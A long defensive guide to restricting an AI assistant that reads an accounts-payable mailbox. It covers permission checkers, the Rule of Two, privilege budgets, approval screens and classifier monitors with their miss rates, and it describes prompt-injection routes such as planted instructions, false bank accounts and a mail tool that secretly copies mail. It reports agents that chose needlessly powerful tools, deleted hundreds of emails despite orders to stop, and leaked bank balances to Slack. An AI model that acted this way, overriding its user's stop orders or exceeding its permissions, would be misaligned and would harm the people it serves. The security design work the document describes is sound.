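FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data as it moves through the agent. The integrity label shows whether the data came from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label shows who may see it. A rule can then block an email whose recipient address came from untrusted data, even if the address looks ordinary.

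According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and reduces how much useful work the agent completes, while FIDES requires someone to label the data sources in advance. For an accounts-payable mailbox, the integrity label is easy to assign because all outside mail is untrusted. The confidentiality labels take more work because contracts, prices and staff correspondence have different permitted readers.

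### How well the designs worked in tests

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. ASB is a similar benchmark with ten scenarios. Sharma and colleagues extended AgentDojo with shopping tasks and with calls that depart from the user's request.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks | Cost |
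|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | About as many completed as without it | 6% of rule changes needed approval |
| Progent on ASB | 3.9%, down from 70.3% | About as many completed as without it | No figure given |
| PAuth on the extended AgentDojo | None of 634 wrong calls went through without a question to the user | 100 of 100 clearly worded tasks ran without a question, and 71 of 100 as originally worded | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each service's translation |
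| SEAgent on AgentDojo and InjecAgent | None | As many completed as without it, on separate benchmarks | Over 38% fewer tokens in tests with several agents, at similar speed |

The percentages should not be read as a ranking. In Progent's main tests, the program imitated a careless user by approving every proposed rule change. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Even without updates, the initial rules reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.5%. Three kinds of attack on the rule updates raised Progent's failure rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many others.

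The researchers tested PAuth differently, by writing incorrect calls directly, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition, and checking whether the service detected them. This is a fair test of the checker because it doesn't depend on how well an attack misleads the model. But the user can still approve a call that PAuth flags.

Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier, so SEAgent's perfect score doesn't cover an imposter such as postmark-mcp, which copied every email after the agent had made a legitimate call.

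A checker remains useful with models that resist injection well. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone, and 0.5% succeeded when it was used with Progent. Later models are harder to mislead, but a checker limits the damage when one fails.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (October 2026) compares a broad token with three stricter arrangements: a token that names the permitted actions and resources, a similar token that is also bound to a private key, and a setup in which a separate policy program makes the decision. The key-bound version handled all eight test cases correctly, including a stolen token and a replayed proof. The experiment shows how to enforce narrow permissions but not how to derive them from a request, because the researchers supplied the list of permitted actions for each task.

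### Checking who will see the output

Most permission checks determine whether the agent, or the user it acts for, may read a document. They should also determine who will see what the agent writes after reading it.

The accounts-payable clerk may read every supplier's contract. Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to draft a reply to supplier A about a disputed price, and the draft mentions that supplier B charges less. Each call to read a contract or draft the reply was allowed, but sending the draft would reveal B's prices to a competitor.

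An audience check would catch this by requiring that everyone who receives the output has permission to see every source behind it. If R(s) is the set of people who may read source s, the audience of an output that draws on sources s₁ to sₙ must be a subset of R(s₁) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ).

| Source the assistant has read | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Supplier A's invoice | Accounts-payable staff and supplier A |
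| The purchase order for supplier A | Accounts-payable staff and supplier A |
| Supplier B's contract | Accounts-payable staff and supplier B |
| A text that draws on all three | Accounts-payable staff only |

The assistant is therefore allowed to show this text to the clerk but not to put it in a draft to supplier A. The same check would stop the assistant from telling the warehouse employee what the company pays its law firm.

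No program can reliably determine which sources a model used for a sentence, so the checker has to count everything the model has read in the session. After a morning of invoices from 40 suppliers, the permitted audience would shrink to the accounts-payable staff, and the checker would block every reply to a supplier. The company can avoid this by starting a new session for each invoice and loading only that supplier's documents. The checker also needs a list of who reads each address, which is hard to keep for a shared mailbox, and it cannot track who reads a message after a recipient forwards it.

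### The Rule of Two

A company that can't label all its data can use a cruder rule. In October 2025, Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent session should have no more than two of these properties:

- It reads untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive data.
- It can communicate with the outside or change something.

The danger comes from the combination. If one property is missing, the usual theft by email can't succeed.

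Reading a mailbox gives the invoice assistant the first two properties at once, so it may not send mail outside the company in the same session. Revoking its mailbox access before it sends wouldn't help, because the text of the messages stays in the model's context. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore makes these properties "sticky", meaning that a session keeps each one until its context is discarded.

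Drafting is a borderline case. Saving a draft changes the mailbox, so under a strict reading the assistant already has all three properties. A company could reasonably treat a draft as internal, since nobody outside receives it until the clerk sends it. But Microsoft's permission for drafting also lets the assistant delete incoming mail, which is certainly a change. A stricter company would give the model only read access and have a small conventional program create the draft after the clerk approves the text.

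The rule also prevents some useful work. An agent that reads suppliers' questions, looks up their payments and answers automatically has all three properties by design. A fresh session doesn't help if the agent has to reread the same mail and records. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner approve an exception for each use, or that a trusted step remove anything dangerous before a separate session continues.

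### A price for extra access

Parkinson and colleagues propose a model that includes the Rule of Two and gives an agent a limited budget for additional access. The agent starts with a small set of permissions that don't use any of the budget, and draws on the budget to get others temporarily. The team has not tested the model on real agents.

The price depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

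multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden properties held)

| Properties held | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 1 / (1 − 0) | 1 |
| One of three | 1 / (1 − 1/3) | 1.5 |
| Two of three | 1 / (1 − 2/3) | 3 |
| All three | Division by zero | Refused |

The program that issues credentials checks for the forbidden combination before it calculates how much of the budget a request would use, so no budget is large enough to allow the third property. To calculate that amount, it multiplies the number of properties the session would have after the request by a weight for the power of each permission. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.

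Suppose reading the mailbox is one of the invoice assistant's free permissions. The session already has two properties, so the multiplier is 3. Temporary access to read purchase orders would use 1 × 3 = 3 units per minute. If the company treats drafts as internal, permission to write them would use 3 × 3 = 9 units per minute. Together they would use 12 units per minute, and the assistant could save units by giving up each permission as soon as it finished with it. A request to send mail outside the company would fail no matter how many units the assistant had left.

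Repeated requests also raise the price. The paper simulates a coding agent that follows an injected instruction and requests access to one private code repository after another. The agent has a budget of 600 units, which refills at five units a minute. The total price rises from 3.5 units a minute after the first request to 49.3 after the eighth, and the agent can't afford a ninth. Soon afterwards the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

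By then the agent has had access to each repository for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy it. It can't publish the copies because the session already has untrusted input and sensitive data, so the credential program blocks the outward channel. In this example the prohibition prevents the leak, and the prices only reduce how much the agent can read. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and they advise companies to prohibit irreversible actions or require approval for each one. The prohibition is enough for the invoice assistant.

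### Agents that choose powerful tools unnecessarily

The case for pricing access rests partly on evidence that agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 models did so in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. That experiment measured something more specific than a preference for power.

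Each scenario gave the model a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. Each tool could complete the task alone. Two other models and then human reviewers checked this before the researchers accepted a scenario. In one scenario, the task was to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel system, while the higher-privilege ones wrote directly to the database or changed every company directory.

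The ordinary tools returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection, when the model first tried them. The model then had up to five turns to retry, try another tool or stop. The researchers counted it as a failure if the model used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

The rate of unnecessary privilege ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to less than 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors caused most of it. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. General safety training didn't reliably help. After one type of safety training, a small Qwen model became much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but its rate of unnecessary privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

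Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test with eight models in October (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). They labeled each tool with its privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
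|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone mostly delayed use of the powerful tool. The model tried all three ordinary tools, received three errors and then used the powerful one, although a second attempt at any ordinary tool would have worked. Labels with irrelevant information, such as response times, didn't reduce early use of the powerful tool for any model, so the content of the label mattered. The experiment made costs visible but set no budget, so it didn't test most of the pricing model.

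The exact rates can change a lot when the study is repeated. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original and 12.9% in the repetition. A low rate can also mean that the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never used a powerful tool too early, but without help it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, usually because it tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors.

The safest response is to withhold the powerful tool. If the invoice assistant's only tool drafts replies in one mailbox, it can't switch to a tool that sends mail from any account. The program around the model can also retry a failed call several times before reporting an error, so that a brief fault at Microsoft doesn't prompt the model to look for another way to do the task.

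### Where rules for a task go wrong

A checker enforces whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. A request such as "add her to the necessary channels" leaves it unclear which channels are necessary, so a model has to guess. The agent can't finish its task if the rules are too narrow, and an attacker can exploit any access they allow beyond what the task needs.

In PAuth's tests, 29 of the 100 original tasks were too vague to run without asking the user a question. Sharma and colleagues treat vagueness as a separate problem, which the agent should solve by restating the request in exact terms before the user signs it. This is sensible for a payment, but it returns some of the work to the user, who might write an email faster than they could specify every recipient and document.

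*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct rules, and people make mistakes when writing them. The paper also warns that injected text could loosen the rules during an update. In the May 2026 version of Progent, the solver detects any such loosening, but a user or an automatic setting can still approve it.

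Rules also block legitimate work that nobody foresaw. Ji and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps applications apart, completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and wrongly stopped up to 20% of legitimate work when tasks needed several tools. In the invoice example, a supplier might write from a new address or send one invoice for two orders. The checker should then refuse the call and pass the invoice to the clerk. If this happens several times a day, someone will probably loosen the rules, so the company should test them on a few months of old invoices before relying on them.

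A permitted call can also carry false content, and none of these designs fully prevents that. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, or attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues therefore left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, real hotel.

The invoice assistant has the same weakness. If it drafts a reply that confirms a false bank account, it may still be using the right tool in the right mailbox and writing to the supplier's recorded address, in which case every rule in its policy allows the call.

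The company can narrow this gap by having a program, rather than the model, fill in exact values. The program can insert the invoice number, amount and account number from the finance system, and reject any draft that contains a different account number. But it would still accept "We have updated your payment details as requested", which contains no number to check.

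## What should happen to an action that cannot be verified?

An action is unverified if no check has shown that an authorised person wants it. Strict rules for each task still let some of these actions through. The company should decide in advance how to treat them, based on how much harm a mistake could do and how much of that harm someone could undo. It can allow the action, save it as a draft, delay it, ask a person or refuse it.

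### Sorting actions by harm

| Action | What a mistake could do | Can the company undo it? | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a message | Hide it, if the label is trash or spam | Yes | Allow, from a fixed list of labels |
| Save a draft | Mislead the person who sends it | Yes, until someone sends it | Allow |
| Move a message | Cause the clerk to overlook it | Yes, if a log records where it was | Allow, up to a daily limit |
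| Share a file | Expose its contents | Partly, because people may have copied it | Ask a person, or refuse if the recipient is outside the company |
| Send a reply | Give someone false or private information | No | Save as a draft, or delay if the text is routine |
| Forward a message | Expose a whole conversation and its attachments | No | Ask a person |
| Delete a message | Destroy a record | Only if the service keeps a copy | Move it to a holding folder instead |
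| Create a forwarding rule | Copy all future mail to an outsider | Only the rule, not the copies | Refuse |

A forwarding rule needs the strictest treatment because it keeps working after the agent stops. If an injected instruction caused the assistant to create one, the mail service would keep copying each new invoice to the attacker even after the company revoked all of the assistant's tokens. Both Microsoft Graph and the Gmail API require a separate settings permission for creating mail rules, so the company can withhold it. An administrator can also block automatic forwarding to outside addresses for the whole organisation.

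The right treatment also depends on the details of the action. Sharing a purchase order with a colleague in accounts payable is routine, but sharing it through a public link is not.

### Drafts and delays

An agent can avoid the irreversible step of sending an email by saving it as a draft, which a person can still discard. Google's Gmail MCP server at first had a tool for drafting emails but none for sending them. If nobody reviews the draft, it stays unsent, which is the right outcome for an unverified message.

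An outbox with a delay sends the message unless someone objects. The agent hands the message to a separate program, which notifies the clerk, waits perhaps 15 minutes and then sends it. That program must hold the only credential for sending, or the agent could skip the wait. Gmail's Undo Send is no substitute, since it allows at most 30 seconds to cancel and works in Google's own apps.

A delay before sending suits messages that do little harm if wrong, such as "We have received invoice 8841", but not messages about bank details, because a clerk in a half-hour meeting would miss the chance to cancel them. The delay should run only during working hours. Otherwise, a message the agent writes at 02:00 will go out before anyone has seen it.

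### Limits on recipients and volume

A fixed list of recipients stops an agent from emailing anyone who isn't on it. The program that handles outgoing mail checks every address, including those in the Cc and Bcc fields, against the list and ignores display names. New suppliers should be added to the list through the finance system, which the agent can't change.

Listing whole domains takes less work, but the company should do this only for domains that one organisation controls. If a small supplier uses a Gmail address, allowing gmail.com would let the agent write to any Gmail user. Even a list of exact addresses doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a supplier's real mailbox.

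A cap on volume limits how far a mistake can spread. If the invoice assistant normally writes 60 drafts a day, a cap of 100 would rarely interfere with its work. The program should count the messages affected rather than the tool calls, because one call can change hundreds of messages. When the agent reaches the cap, the program should stop it and alert someone, because a faulty agent that was only paused until the next day could repeat its mistakes every day.

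Simply counting actions treats a hundred labels like a hundred emails. Parkinson and colleagues point to a 2026 design called the Irreversibility Budget, which weights each action by the loss it would leave behind and limits the total loss in a given period. The company could approximate this with separate caps, such as 500 labels, 100 drafts and no deletions. No cap prevents a single harmful email, so the company still needs the recipient list.

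### Isolated sessions for untrusted mail

An injected instruction can do more damage if it stays in the agent's memory and affects later work. Zhang and colleagues propose a design in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts outsiders. For each task, it gives a new agent only the necessary data. This temporary agent deals with the outside world and then ceases to exist, along with any injected instruction that misled it.

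The temporary agent still has to return some output, which could carry the attack further. Zhang and colleagues filter that output. The invoice assistant can use a stricter filter that allows the session reading an email to return only an invoice number, an amount, a date and an order number. A program can reject a date that contains a sentence. The body of a reply has to be free text, so it should go to the clerk and never into the instructions for another session.

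### Deletion that someone can undo

The company can replace the agent's deletion tool with one that moves messages to a holding folder. The new tool records each message's previous folder and labels, so a person can restore a whole batch with one command. After, say, 30 days, an ordinary program empties the folder. Someone should look through it before then, because a missing invoice may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

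This works only if the agent can't delete messages some other way. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission includes deletion, so the program around the model must hold the access token and offer no deletion tool.

Microsoft advises companies to rehearse recovery as they would test any other feature, by disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and reversing a bulk mistake. They might find that the restore command works for ten messages but fails for 5,000. They would also learn how long it takes to stop the agent, which mattered in one of the incidents below.

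### Two mistakes without an attacker

#### The deleted inbox

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted mail from her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she had told it to "confirm before acting", and it continued despite her orders to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

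Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believed the larger inbox triggered compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program replaces earlier parts with a summary, which can leave out an instruction. Yue's explanation is plausible, but she did not present it as the result of an investigation.

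A cap would have stopped the agent after the first few deletions, whatever the cause. A holding folder would have let Yue restore the messages. She also needed a way to stop the agent from outside it, such as a button on her phone that disables the program holding the agent's access token, because the model has to interpret any order typed into the chat.

The successful trial was falsely reassuring because it was too small to reproduce the fault. Before connecting an agent to a large mailbox, a company can test it on a full-sized copy, in a session long enough to trigger compaction.

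#### The bank balances in Slack

Around the start of October 2026, an AI agent used by Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, posted his bank balances to a Slack channel for his company's executives. Tangermann (2026) reports that the post, a "monthly financial audit", appeared under Mac's own name and itemised costs such as septic tank drains for a home gym. When Mac complained, the agent apologised and offered to delete the post.

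The agent was Grok Bot. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a user's Bots share one cloud computer, where they can sign in to the user's applications, and they return to the user only when something needs approval. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to this shared computer. Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) describes the product as stopping for approval before it sends, publishes, pays or deletes. In Mac's case, either no such prompt appeared or it did not prevent the mistake.

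Deleting the post can't undo the disclosure to colleagues who read it, but a fixed list of destinations would have stopped the agent from posting it. An agent that handles personal finances needs to write to one person, so its list can contain only a private conversation with that person. Separate computers and credentials for personal and company work would also have stopped the post, because the agent with access to the bank would have had no access to Slack.

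Recipient lists and message caps would help with other mistakes of this kind. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions a software engineer, Chris Boyd, whose OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 unwanted iMessages to random contacts. A cap of five messages an hour would have limited the agent to five in the first hour.

### How carefully do people approve?

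People who see many approval requests stop reading them, so asking a person about every doubtful action may be less safe than it seems. The most commonly cited evidence is that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues use this figure to argue that narrow permissions shift work onto users, who then approve too much.

The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent. The article mentions it in passing and doesn't give the number of users, the period or the share of prompts that were dangerous. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands.

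Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives better evidence, from a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor hired the testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

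The testers worked on projects that weren't their own, in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling real payments. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

In the same article, Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with no review.

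Asking a reviewer saves an average of *d* × *p* × *L*, where *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, and *L* is the irreversible loss it would cause. Suppose one reply in 1,000 would cause a loss of $20,000, so *p* × *L* is $20. A reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes then saves an average of $18 per question. The saving falls to $3.40 at the early detection rate from the coding study and to $1 at the late rate. Emails may be easier to judge than shell commands, but the company still gains more by asking a few questions that people read than by asking many that go unread.

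Users do consider some requests carefully. Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as poor design. But a plan gives them something to disagree with, and one decision about a plan can replace dozens of decisions about its steps.

### What an approval screen must show

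A person can't make an informed decision about "Allow the assistant to send an email?" The screen has to show the facts that would reveal a mistake:

| What to show | Example | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The exact recipients, including blind copies | billing@supp1ier.example, not on the supplier's record | A look-alike domain |
| The complete text and attachments | A reply with supplier B's contract attached | A leak to a competitor |
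| Who or what started the task | An email from outside the company, with a link to it | An injected instruction |
| Differences from the company's records | The account number ends in 4471, but the record has 9026 | A false bank account |
| Whether anyone can undo the action | "Nobody can recall this message" | Haste |

A program should build this screen from the tool call, not from the model's description of it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automatic checker because the agent could produce persuasive reasons for a bad action. Such reasons could also persuade a tired clerk. If the screen includes the model's explanation, it should come after the details of the tool call.

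The approval should also apply only to the content on the screen. The program can compute a hash of the recipients, text and attachments when the clerk approves, and refuse to send anything with a different hash. This would catch an agent that changed the draft after approval. A malicious mail tool like postmark-mcp, which added a blind copy to emails, could still do so after the check, so the check should run in the last program the company controls before the mail service.

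### How current products ask

Google relies on a person, through the confirmation prompts in its Workspace MCP servers.

Anthropic, by contrast, began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps for individual and team plans in late October 2026. In this mode, the user no longer approves each action. Instead, an automatic check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. A company that has connected Claude to a mailbox should check which mode its staff are using. Administrators of enterprise plans receive an email before their default changes.

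OpenAI offers a similar mode, called Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex. OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, is one of the products that, as Tangermann notes, encourage people to hand over their email logins. Microsoft advises companies that build their own agents to keep an explicit list of the high-impact operations an agent may perform, in addition to the extra approvals described earlier. Each company has to decide whether sending mail counts as high-impact, which it does for an accounts-payable mailbox.

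Because these defaults change, a company should test each product before relying on it. An employee can ask the agent to email a harmless sentence to a test address and see whether a prompt appears and what it shows. The test is worth repeating after major updates.

### Letting a second model approve

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented example of a model that reviews another model's actions. Fixed rules first allow harmless operations, such as reading a file. For most other actions, a classifier decides in two stages. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

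Anthropic has published these error rates for two versions of the system:

| What the classifier judged | Error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% that were harmless |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the later study with testers | Missed 11% |
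| Attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The first three rows describe the earlier version. Its quick check alone would have missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The slower stage removed most of those false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions.

In the study with testers, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Habitual approval therefore adds almost nothing to a good classifier, though careful approval might add a lot.

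Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work, for example, hasn't mentioned overwriting its history. Yue's case suggests a similar problem with email, where a user might ask an agent to tidy an inbox without mentioning deleting hundreds of messages. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

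#### Misleading the second model

Parkinson and colleagues object that an attacker can subvert the reviewing model too. Anthropic's main defence is to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so the text of an attacker's email never reaches it directly. A separate program scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspected injections.

This defence prevents the classifier from checking where the agent found a value, because the classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose the clerk asks the invoice assistant to answer a supplier, and a false email leads the assistant to confirm a new bank account. The classifier receives the clerk's request and a draft that looks like a reply, but not the email or the supplier's record, so it can't detect that the account is false. A program that compares account numbers would catch this if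 the draft contains one.

Adversarial tests have shown good results so far. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 5.83% succeeded. But even with no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time, so most of the resistance came from the models, not the classifier. The attacks had also been prepared against an older Claude model, which makes the test easier to pass than one with attacks designed for auto mode.

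A second model is most useful for reversible actions that are too numerous for people to review, such as moving or labelling messages. Fixed rules should decide the rest. Anthropic does something similar for data leaks, which its classifier is designed never to approve, even if the user asks. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### The invoice assistant's rules

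The company can now write a rule for every action the assistant might try. An ordinary program applies these rules, and the assistant has no permission to send mail or change mailbox settings.

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Read an invoice and look up its order | Allow, in a new session for each invoice |
| Label a message "matched" or "query" | Allow |
| Reply to a supplier's recorded address | Save as a draft, up to 100 a day |
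| Reply to any other address | Refuse, and show the clerk the original email |
| Answer a request to change bank or contact details | Refuse, and start the telephone check |
| Move a message to the holding folder | Allow, up to 20 a day, with a log |
| Delete a message | Refuse |
| Send, forward or share anything | Refuse, and leave it to the clerk |
| Create a forwarding rule | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse, and stop the session after three refusals in a row |

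With Gmail's read-only grant, the clerk copies each proposed reply from the invoice software, and the assistant can't label or move messages.

The clerk still reads up to 100 drafts a day, which could become as automatic as approving shell commands. The program can reduce the reading by filling in standard sentences itself and highlighting only the text the model wrote. The company can also measure the clerk's attention by occasionally inserting a draft with an obvious error, such as a wrong amount, and blocking it if the clerk tries to send it. If the clerk misses several, the company should reduce the number of drafts or divide them among more people.
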